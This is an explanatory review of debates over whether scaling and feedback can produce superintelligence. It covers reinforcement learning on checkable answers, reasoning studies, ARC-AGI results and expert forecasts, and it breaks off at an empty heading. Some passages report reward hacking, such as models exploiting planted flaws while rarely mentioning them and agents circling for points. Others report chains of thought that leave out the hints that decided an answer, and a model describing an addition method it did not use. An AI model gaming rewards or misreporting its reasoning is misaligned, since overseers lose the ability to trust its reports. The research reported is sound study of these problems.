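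Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. Some AI judges have given good marks to answers that were only punctuation or a generic opening promising careful reasoning. Fixed rules have gaps too, since a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. In controlled studies, accepting wrong answers generally did more damage than rejecting right ones.

Feedback drift occurs when the judge changes along with the model and both become less accurate. For example, a system with no answer key might reward whichever answer is most common. If five of eight attempts share the same mistake and three are right, the group-relative formula gives each wrong attempt +0.77 and each right one −1.29. The next vote will probably favor the mistake even more. In a system called SPELL, a judge trained only on its own majority votes could end up marking every answer correct. SPELL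 limits this problem by also testing the judge on questions with known answers.

Curriculum collapse can happen when a model invents its own tasks. If it is rewarded when the solver fails, it produces impossible tasks, and if it is rewarded when the solver succeeds, it produces trivial ones. A common remedy is to reward the task-writing model with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward is highest when half succeed and zero when all or none do. It is also the square of the standard deviation in the group-relative formula, so it favours tasks on which the solver's attempts differ most. The reward doesn't stop tasks from becoming repetitive, so some systems also reward variety or draw new tasks from documents.

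Environment errors arise when a practice world behaves differently from the real one. A model trained to book flights on a simulated website may learn that site's quirks. If a second model judges from screenshots whether the booking succeeded, the second model's mistakes affect every practice session.

### What people still supply

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs fewer people to grade responses, but people still have to write or collect hard questions and find correct answers to them. For programming, they choose the language, write the specifications and decide what the tests cover. An agent that uses software needs applications to practise on and a record of what counts as success.

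When a task has no single right answer, developers often score responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for that task. Yang and colleagues describe a medical model, Baichuan M2, that was trained on conversations with simulated patients. Another model wrote the criteria for each conversation, but the underlying standards came from medical records and doctors' views of good practice. Rubrics let developers apply an expert's judgement to many responses, but the scoring also misses whatever the expert left out.

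DeepSeek also relied on people. Where it had no reliable way to check answers, it used human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. But hard questions and reliable checkers are expensive to make in fields where few people know the answers.

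Models can take over part of this work. The Absolute Zero Reasoner invents programming tasks, solves them and checks the results with an ordinary Python interpreter. This works because the interpreter, which people built long ago, can check any number of new programs with little computation and almost no bias. A system that invents questions about medieval history has no equivalent way to check its answers.

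### Consequences for the narrow and broad readings

R1-Zero is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading, in which more scale and people's own judgements are enough, because its largest gain in mathematics came from answer checks, which that reading excludes. RLHF had barely changed GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, whereas answer checks multiplied R1-Zero's AIME score by five. The models and tests were different, so the gains can't be compared directly, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the pretrained model already had the ability and that better human feedback might have drawn it out. Yue and colleagues' results give that reply some support, but nobody has shown human ratings drawing out ability on anything like this scale.

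The claim holds up much better on the broad reading, which allows any feedback that people set up. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate, however hard the task is for people. This is plausible because a checker can reward a solution that no person could have written. Training still requires the model to succeed sometimes, or a series of easier tasks that leads up to the hard one.

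This training also needs a way to check answers, and many intellectual tasks have none. Learning to reason about checkable problems helps somewhat with other tasks, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting chains of thought help much less with general question answering than with mathematics or code. For scaling and human feedback, in the broad sense, to lead to superintelligence, either that transfer has to become much stronger or people and machines have to find reliable checks for most of the work that now depends on expert judgment.

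## Whether the models' reasoning is human-like, 2025–2026

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them, so researchers cannot tell from its scores whether it reasons as people do. Whether a model that writes out steps is reasoning at all depends largely on how reasoning is defined. To tell whether it works the way a person does, researchers would need to know what happens inside the model and which mistakes it makes. The answer would not settle whether superintelligence requires human-like reasoning.

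### Reasoning without understanding

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, defines reasoning by what it achieves, as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. By that definition, a system that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it doesn't understand the steps. People also learn to reason partly by imitation. A student may use the quadratic formula correctly for years without being able to explain why it works. Kempt and Lavie therefore think "stochastic parrot" no longer fits these models, since a parrot doesn't learn from listening to itself.

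Kempt and Lavie don't think the models reason as people do. They say the models lack grounding, meaning experience of the things their words refer to, and the common sense that tells a person when an intermediate result is absurd. This makes the models' reasoning brittle, because one wrong step can carry through to the answer. Kempt and Lavie suggest asking whether a model's reasoning is human-level instead of whether it is human-like. That is a sensible way to decide what to use a model for, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning is human-like.

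### Galileo and the Wright brothers

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that the models lack causal theory. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all of that text would put the Earth at the centre, so the model would describe Galileo as deluded for claiming that the Earth goes round the Sun. In their account, a model's beliefs follow the frequency of statements in its training text, whereas a person can believe something that the existing data count against and then look for new data. They call this mismatch between data and belief a data-belief asymmetry, and consider it essential to new knowledge.

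The main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. In 1903, the New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that year, within weeks of a rival's public failure. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to test.

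The Galileo example assumes that a model can only repeat the majority view. This is more plausible for a model with only pretraining than for one like R1-Zero, whose training rewards a right answer even when most attempts give a popular wrong one. In 1633, though, nobody had a set of known correct answers in astronomy to train such a model against. Felin and Holweg would presumably reply that the important work is deciding what to check.

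Holding a belief against the evidence is also not enough. Tycho Brahe, another of Felin and Holweg's examples, believed in astrology, and they admit that they picked a case in which the stubborn belief turned out to be right. The Wrights also had a workshop where they could test their theory. A model that can run experiments is closer to their position than one that can only read, and Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe.

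Kempt and Lavie object that most people, most of the time, do not reason like Newton either. This is a fair reason to call the models reasoners, but it gives less support to the claim that scaling leads toward superintelligence, since a superintelligence would have to reason better than Newton.

*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026) makes the causal objection more precise with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Questions about association concern how likely Y is when one observes X, written P(Y | X). Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in summer, so drownings are more likely when ice cream sales are high. Questions about intervention concern how likely Y is if somebody sets X, written P(Y | do(X)). Banning ice cream, for example, would not prevent drownings. Counterfactual questions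 concern a particular past case, such as whether this patient would have survived without the treatment. Data from one level alone are not enough to answer questions at the next.

This is a mathematical result about data, and it doesn't straightforwardly apply to text. A model that has read reports of clinical trials has read about interventions and their results, even though it carried out none of them. Grimaldi accepts that models often answer simple counterfactual questions correctly, and proposes a harder test, which is to describe the same patient in several ways, changing the order of the facts or adding irrelevant details, and see whether the answer stays the same. It should change only when the causes change. This would be a good test of the objection, but Grimaldi reports no results from it.

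### A proof that proves too much

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning the resources needed grow too fast for any realistic amount of computing power. They conclude that current systems are at best "decoys". If they are right, no amount of scaling will produce human-like reasoning.

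The proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did. From these she must find a program A, no longer than a set length, that picks a suitable behaviour for a new situation s slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. But a method that could always produce such a program could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. Complexity theorists consider that problem intractable, so no efficient method can always produce such a program.

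Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof errs by requiring a method that always works, on any data a computer could efficiently generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is a particular kind of data with a lot of structure. Someone predicting people's chess moves, for example, can rule out every illegal move. The mathematics would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labelled photographs", so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to recognise photographs, which they have done since 2012, or even learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

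This reply seems decisive against the proof, although Kempt and Lavie accept the proof and argue around it. The reply doesn't show that learning to think like a person is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't say it does. It might still be intractable, but showing this would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arguments about what a system can learn do not show what existing models have learned. Human-like output is weak evidence of a human-like process. Researchers quoted by Radboud University give the example of tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood their cause. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) compares learning about human language from a language model's output to learning how birds fly by studying a Cessna.

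Researchers can sometimes look at a model's reasoning directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified patterns in its internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, followed how these influence each other, and tested the result by switching some off. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Combining an estimate in the low-to-mid nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

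When asked how it got the answer, the model replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing showed nothing like it. The model apparently learned to add from many sums and to explain addition from many explanations, with no connection between the two.

People who add on paper carry the 1, but people who add in their heads may also combine a rough estimate with a remembered fact. People are also often wrong about how their own minds work. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but denied that its position had influenced their choice. A false explanation is therefore not a sign of an inhuman process. The model's two parallel routes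 to the sum are better evidence of an inhuman process, at least for this small task, which it answered immediately and without written working.

### Whether the written steps matter

Models trained to reason write down their working and draw on it to produce the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the working mentions what determined the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

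The same researchers then trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Ordinary training on correct answers made the written reasoning more faithful at first, but the share of hints mentioned levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

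These tests put the models at a disadvantage, because the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything. A model may have to write out its steps to do a long calculation, but even then the content of the words may not be what helps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* cites an experiment in which a model needed either written-out steps or meaningless filler tokens to do a task, and both worked equally well. That model needed the additional computation, not the sentences. A chain of thought that reads like a person's is therefore poor evidence that the model thinks like one.

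### Which mistakes models share with people

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same argument would prove that dogs are flowers. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. Both people and models did better on syllogisms like this one, and on two other kinds of reasoning problem, when logic and common belief agreed. Models could pick up this bias by imitating human text, or people and models could both develop it because what is usually true is a useful guide.

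Other mistakes are less human-like. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of them correctly when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person might guess at a word they couldn't read, but the decoding procedure is equally easy for both kinds of message. The researchers later found that OpenAI's o1 did much better on such tasks. Training on checkable answers had reduced the effect of learning to predict text, but o1 still did worse when the answer was improbable.

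Felin and Holweg point out that when researchers slightly reworded well-known puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem, models did much worse than people and made mistakes that people find obvious. Both results suggest that the models relied more on how familiar a problem looked than a person who understood the method would.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known attempt to measure this weakness. They distrusted mathematics exams because models may have seen the questions in training, so they used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules. A program checked every move.

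In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

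On the easiest versions, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were far below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

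In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models had failed some puzzles that nobody can solve. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stop listing moves on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. However, there were few trials, and the models could have recalled the program because it is a standard textbook exercise.

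Long lists are also unforgiving. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes T tokens without a mistake with probability p to the power T. With Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if 99.99% of tokens are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
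| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | Practically zero |

A very small and constant error rate could therefore look like a collapse. It would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since they may have already known it and slipped while carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to distinguish errors in choosing a move from errors in recording it, which is to give the model the best strategy and require it to write down each move and the resulting position.

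A constant rate of slips per move cannot be the whole explanation. It would put the first mistake at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Length limits also explain little, because by Lawsen's own calculation the models had room for at least twelve disks, and most failed before nine. The impossible puzzles don't explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web, which fits the results on ciphers and reworded puzzles.

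A follow-up paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. It reports that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers tested only solvable cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time.

Apple's experiment did not test people. Most people would also lose track of a thousand moves if they had to write them down without seeing the disks. But someone who understood that the pattern stays the same would be unlikely to manage 100 moves with ten disks and then fail sooner with twelve. The experiment is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 applied a method less consistently than a person who understands it would, but much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit.

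### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike those it has seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require almost no knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

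An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Tasks in its successor, ARC-AGI-2, combined several rules or made a rule depend on context. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that at least two people had solved each task, but o3 scored 3%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each action does and what the goal is, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

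By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the third, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The software around a model evidently accounts for part of its score, but even the scores on the standard setup are far above those from March.

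Felin and Holweg cited Chollet's test to support their view that language models only repeat solutions from their training data. That view no longer fits the scores. They also considered formulating a problem a higher ability than solving one. ARC-AGI-3 requires a little problem formulation, since the player must discover the goal, but discovering a goal that a game designer has hidden is still much easier than realizing, as the Wrights did, that flight was largely a problem of steering.

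The scores are evidence of human-level reasoning about unfamiliar problems of this kind, but they can't show that Astra finds a rule the way a person does. Developers can also prepare for the format with the practice tasks that ARC publishes, so between the launch of each version of the test and a high score, the models may have become better at reasoning in general, better at these puzzles, or both.

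### How much experience learning takes

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they propose. Surprisingly many concern learning. According to these arguments, a network could in principle produce human-level language but probably could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.

Models need more data than people. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. They put the training data of a leading model in early 2024 at 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as much. The gap is smaller but still large in Go. A professional who played five games every day for 30 years would play about 55,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million.

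Comparing word counts is not quite fair, because children and models learn different things from different material. A five-year-old can't write software or discuss contract law in a dozen languages, as a model can. Cuskley and colleagues stress that children also get tone of voice, gestures and a shared situation, and that they learn by talking to people who respond. A child who hears "cup" while somebody hands her one can also learn from the object and the gesture. Training text is mostly careful writing by adults for other adults.

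The BabyLM Challenge limits models to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child might hear by age 14. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report that the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, on tests mainly of grammar and basic language understanding. Much of the extra data that other models use therefore goes toward knowledge and skills beyond grammar, and some of it makes up for inefficient training methods.

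A trained model can learn some things from very little. It infers an ARC rule from a few examples, as people do. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so Astra's full score on the adapted setup means it learned unfamiliar games from about as little experience as people needed. But this learning happens within one session and doesn't change the model's parameters. To retain what it learned about a game, the model has to keep notes or go through more training, whereas a person still remembers the game the next day.

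### How far the reasoning step holds

Superintelligence doesn't seem to require human-like reasoning. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every Go player after learning the game in an order no beginner would follow, and language models have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, whether or not they reasoned as people do. Even Grimaldi, who thinks AI should learn from the brain, wants it to reproduce what the brain achieves and does not expect the brain or AI to follow Pearl's formal rules. A difference in reasoning matters if it makes a system fail where a person would succeed, as with the improbable messages and the short river crossing.

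The evidence indicates that models reason as well as people on a growing range of problems, but only partly in the same way. They share some human biases and can learn a new rule from a few examples, but they add numbers by a different method from the one they describe, and their explanations often omit what determined the answer. Feedback improved their results much more clearly than it made their reasoning human-like. DeepSeek needed separate examples to make R1's reasoning readable. Rewarding correct answers favours any method that finds them, so there is no particular reason to expect more of this training to make the method more human-like.

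## Researchers' forecasts and the case for different methods, 2025–2026

Superintelligence may not require human-like reasoning, but it may still require something that scaling and feedback can't supply. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran the best-known survey on the question for a report by 24 researchers on the future of their field. Of the researchers who responded, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce even AGI.

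### Who answered, and what they meant

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have picked the topic because they had strong views on it.

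The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its numbers. TechSpot reported the result as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models, but an "approach" can also include training methods. A researcher who expected AGI from the same kind of network with a new training method could reasonably have answered either way. Respondents answered by early 2025, when training on checkable answers was still new. The survey is decent evidence that most of the field doubted scaling at the time, but it doesn't show whether they doubted only the addition of computing power and data or current training methods as well.

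In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger survey about researchers' worries, with answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited in mid-2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. That inference is weak, because someone can expect superintelligence in ten years and still worry more about fraud this year.

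The most recent expert assessment comes from a 12-person panel that Stanford University convenes every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's conclusions from November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, though the last of these is itself a form of scaling. The panel is not fully independent of the AAAI's, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on both and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI's chapter on AGI.

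### A model of the world

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI report describes systems that struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past events. Several well-known critics of scaling attribute such gaps to a particular missing component, and some have founded companies to develop it.

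Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks human-level AI needs a model of how the world works, learned from more than text. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta in 2025. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on an AI news site, uses driving to illustrate the problem. Its writer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours and has had no accident in more than 14 years. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, but still sometimes drive in circles for no clear reason. At 30 miles an hour, the writer would have covered 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads.

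The comparison is a little unfair, because most of Waymo's miles are ordinary trips and not driving lessons. But it fits LeCun's explanation. A teenager starting to drive already knows how objects move, what happens when they collide and what a pedestrian is likely to do, and so has much less to learn.

LeCun's alternative to the language model is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to guess where every shard of a dropped glass will land, which nobody can know. JEPA predicts only a compressed description of what comes next. If x is the present scene and y the following one, an encoder E turns each into a list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the second list from the first. In its simplest form, training reduces

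‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

The encoder can then leave out the shards and keep the fact that the glass broke. It could also turn every scene into the same list, so designers have to add something to prevent this. Otherwise the predictions would always be correct but useless. With a good predictor, a robot could compare the likely results of several actions before acting.

The results so far are modest. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before on command, but this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend this approach.

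Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that generate scenes. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an environment that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. World Labs, which raised $1 billion in 2026, admits that such systems, including its own, show what a viewer would see rather than what is there. The head of Odyssey, another startup, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

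World models will need far more data to improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The people building world models therefore still rely on scaling, but with different data and, in LeCun's case, a different architecture. It is also unsettled whether text prediction can produce a world model. The Othello network formed a model of its board, but the taxi network's map of New York was full of impossible streets.

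### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", think the main problem is what a system learns from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to training systems on ratings that people give before seeing the results. An expert who rates a chatbot's fitness plan is guessing whether it would work. If the expert would reject the best plan, the ratings won't teach the model to suggest it. Silver and Sutton propose that the system learn from what happens to the user afterwards, such as changes in resting heart rate and sleep.

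Under this view, people can still give feedback, as long as they have seen the result. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is judging a consequence, while someone who rates the recipe without tasting the cake is not. The cake-eater's verdict fits both the narrow and broad readings, while data from a heart-rate sensor fits only the broad one.

Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, which an automatic checker verifies. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated some 100 million more. Like the version of AlphaGo that began with human games, it went far beyond the human data it started with.

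Sutton argued in a 2025 interview that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. This describes pretraining fairly, but it is less accurate for models that have also learned from whether the programs they wrote ran.

Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. The company has no product yet. The best evidence for the plan is still AlphaZero, which learned games whose rules determine who won. In most other work, someone must choose which outcomes to reward, and they can choose badly. When OpenAI researchers rewarded agents for points in a boat-racing game, the agents drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Finding out whether a fitness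 plan works, for example, takes far longer than playing a game of Go.

### Generalisation and new concepts

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, an early demonstration of what scale could do. In an interview, he described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student but even more extreme, because they generalise much worse than people do.

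This would explain why a model can do very well on a test and then make an odd mistake in ordinary work. Sutskever has not explained how to fix the problem, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, has not disclosed its methods, so outsiders can assess his account of the problem but not his solution.

Another group of critics wants to bring back symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as concepts and rules that a person can read. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some small holes. He thinks people form new ideas by changing their network of concepts, whereas a trained model can only recombine what it has stored. His startup, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with symbolic procedures.

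In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. It proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and the company says the design worked. But when two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced files for a design they thought looked similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea was probably in the training text. The demonstration doesn't show that the symbolic part added anything.

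Many researchers share Cao's instinct, though. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic. "Half" is hard to interpret, because a language model that writes proofs for a proof checker combines a neural network with a symbolic program, and there is no obvious way to measure the share of each.

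### Obstacles that fell

All these arguments could be right about current models but wrong about future ones, because researchers have overcome limits that once looked fundamental. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the answer isn't clear. They note that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass. Models now write long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them.

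A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes an older assumption that people would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. Nobody gave language models a dictionary, yet they learned to represent meaning while learning to predict the next word. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

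Researchers overcame the two obstacles in different ways. Training on a huge amount of text was enough for word meaning, as an advocate of scaling would hope, but long chains of reasoning also took a new kind of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the field is good at overcoming obstacles, with new architectures if necessary, so they don't need to distinguish the two cases. One can agree with them that superintelligence may come soon and still reject the claim that scaling and feedback are enough.

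The more direct case for scaling is that it keeps working. Transformer reports that most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future, and finds little hard evidence that this will stop soon. None of the alternatives comes close to a language model's range of abilities. Even if a better method exists, language models could reach AGI before anyone gets that method to work, and they could help find it.

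Demis Hassabis puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. Otherwise, he expects existing techniques to scale up to AGI "with some innovation", so he seems to think scaling alone probably won't be enough. OpenAI has also hedged by hiring Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI against events. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group whose predictions were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly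 so.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
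| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most forecasters on both tests in the table. He says he made two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year reaches 32% after four years, but someone who sees the first two-point gain and assumes two points a year might expect 10%.

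A 2025 forecast was consistent with the 2054 estimate from 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting project known as LEAP, reported that its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040.

Bold forecasts, by contrast, have mostly overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the boldest public predictions. Of the five settled by August, only the prediction that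 AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 failed, as did Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results don't contradict Todd's, because the site picks out the boldest claims, while Todd mostly looked at what panels of forecasters expected.

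Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to grade. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. In spring 2026, its panel's median date for this was 2050. The record in mathematics is only a moderate reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, because a system could prove great theorems and still fall short of good lawyers and managers.

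### What a wrong forecast can't tell

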